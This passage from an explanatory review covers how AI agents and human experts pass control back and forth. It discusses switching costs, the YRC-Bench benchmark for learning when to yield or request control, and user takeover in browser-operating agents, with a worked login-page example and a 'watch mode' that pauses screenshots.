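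Costs and risks changed the division of work as expected. When the agent started and each incident had half the usual effect on later ones, the human was in control less than 1% of the time. Her share rose to 46% at the usual strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength. A higher switching fee made the starting party more likely to stay in control, so the human worked less if the agent had started and more if she had. A company with costly switches should therefore choose carefully who begins the task, because that party tends to stay in control.

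### Learning to hand back without practice

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench (for "yielding and requesting control"), a benchmark for learning to share control when no expert is available during training. The agent has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with an expert. It then faces unfamiliar tasks with an expert present, and each step the expert takes incurs a penalty. Many earlier systems could only ask for help, but here the agent must also learn when to take control back.

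Danesh and colleagues choose a rule before the real test by simulating it with two versions of the agent. They train a deliberately weak version to act as the novice and use the fully trained agent as the expert. A rule that shares control well between these two should also share it well between the agent and a real expert.

They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments. A rule that called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in the rehearsal, beat more elaborate methods in several of them. The researchers also trained rules with full access to the expert and the test tasks, to see how much improvement was possible. These rules brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments, so sharing control could bring gains that the ordinary methods didn't achieve. The rehearsal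 seemed to work, since replacing it with a perfect prediction of test performance helped little in most environments. The main weakness was that the methods were limited to simple rules, such as deferring when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold.

The success of random calling depends on there being no penalty for switching. A rule that tosses a fair coin at every step would change who is in control about 50 times in 100 steps. With a simulated expert, these switches carry no extra penalty, but no engineer could work that way. All the experts in the benchmark were programs, so its results are better evidence of how hard it is to time a hand-back than of how useful hand-backs are with people.

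### Taking over from a computer-using agent

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop for their users are the most familiar systems in which control can come back. In their review, Feng and colleagues name OpenAI's Operator and a research browser called Orca as systems that let the user take over the environment. A third, Cocoa, instead lets the user take over individual steps of the agent's plan.

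A login page shows why such agents need a way to regain control. Suppose a booking takes ten stages, and the second is a login that only the user can complete. The agent succeeds at each of the other stages with probability 0.98, the user costs 12 per stage, and a finished booking is worth 100. If the user logs in and hands back control, the task has an expected value of 71.6 at the start. If her takeover were permanent, she would have to do nine stages at a total cost of 108, and the task wouldn't be worth starting. With hand-back, the task is worth starting as long as the fee for returning control is below 73, so even a clumsy way of returning it is much better than a permanent takeover.

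Some of that overhead comes from what the agent misses while the user is working. Feng and colleagues describe a related feature, "watch mode", in which the agent keeps working on pages with sensitive content, such as bank accounts and email, only while the user supervises it directly. According to their review, OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent stop taking their regular screenshots in this mode. Stopping screenshots during a takeover would likewise keep the user's password out of the agent's records. But the agent would also have no record of anything else the user changed, so it would have to inspect the page again before continuing.
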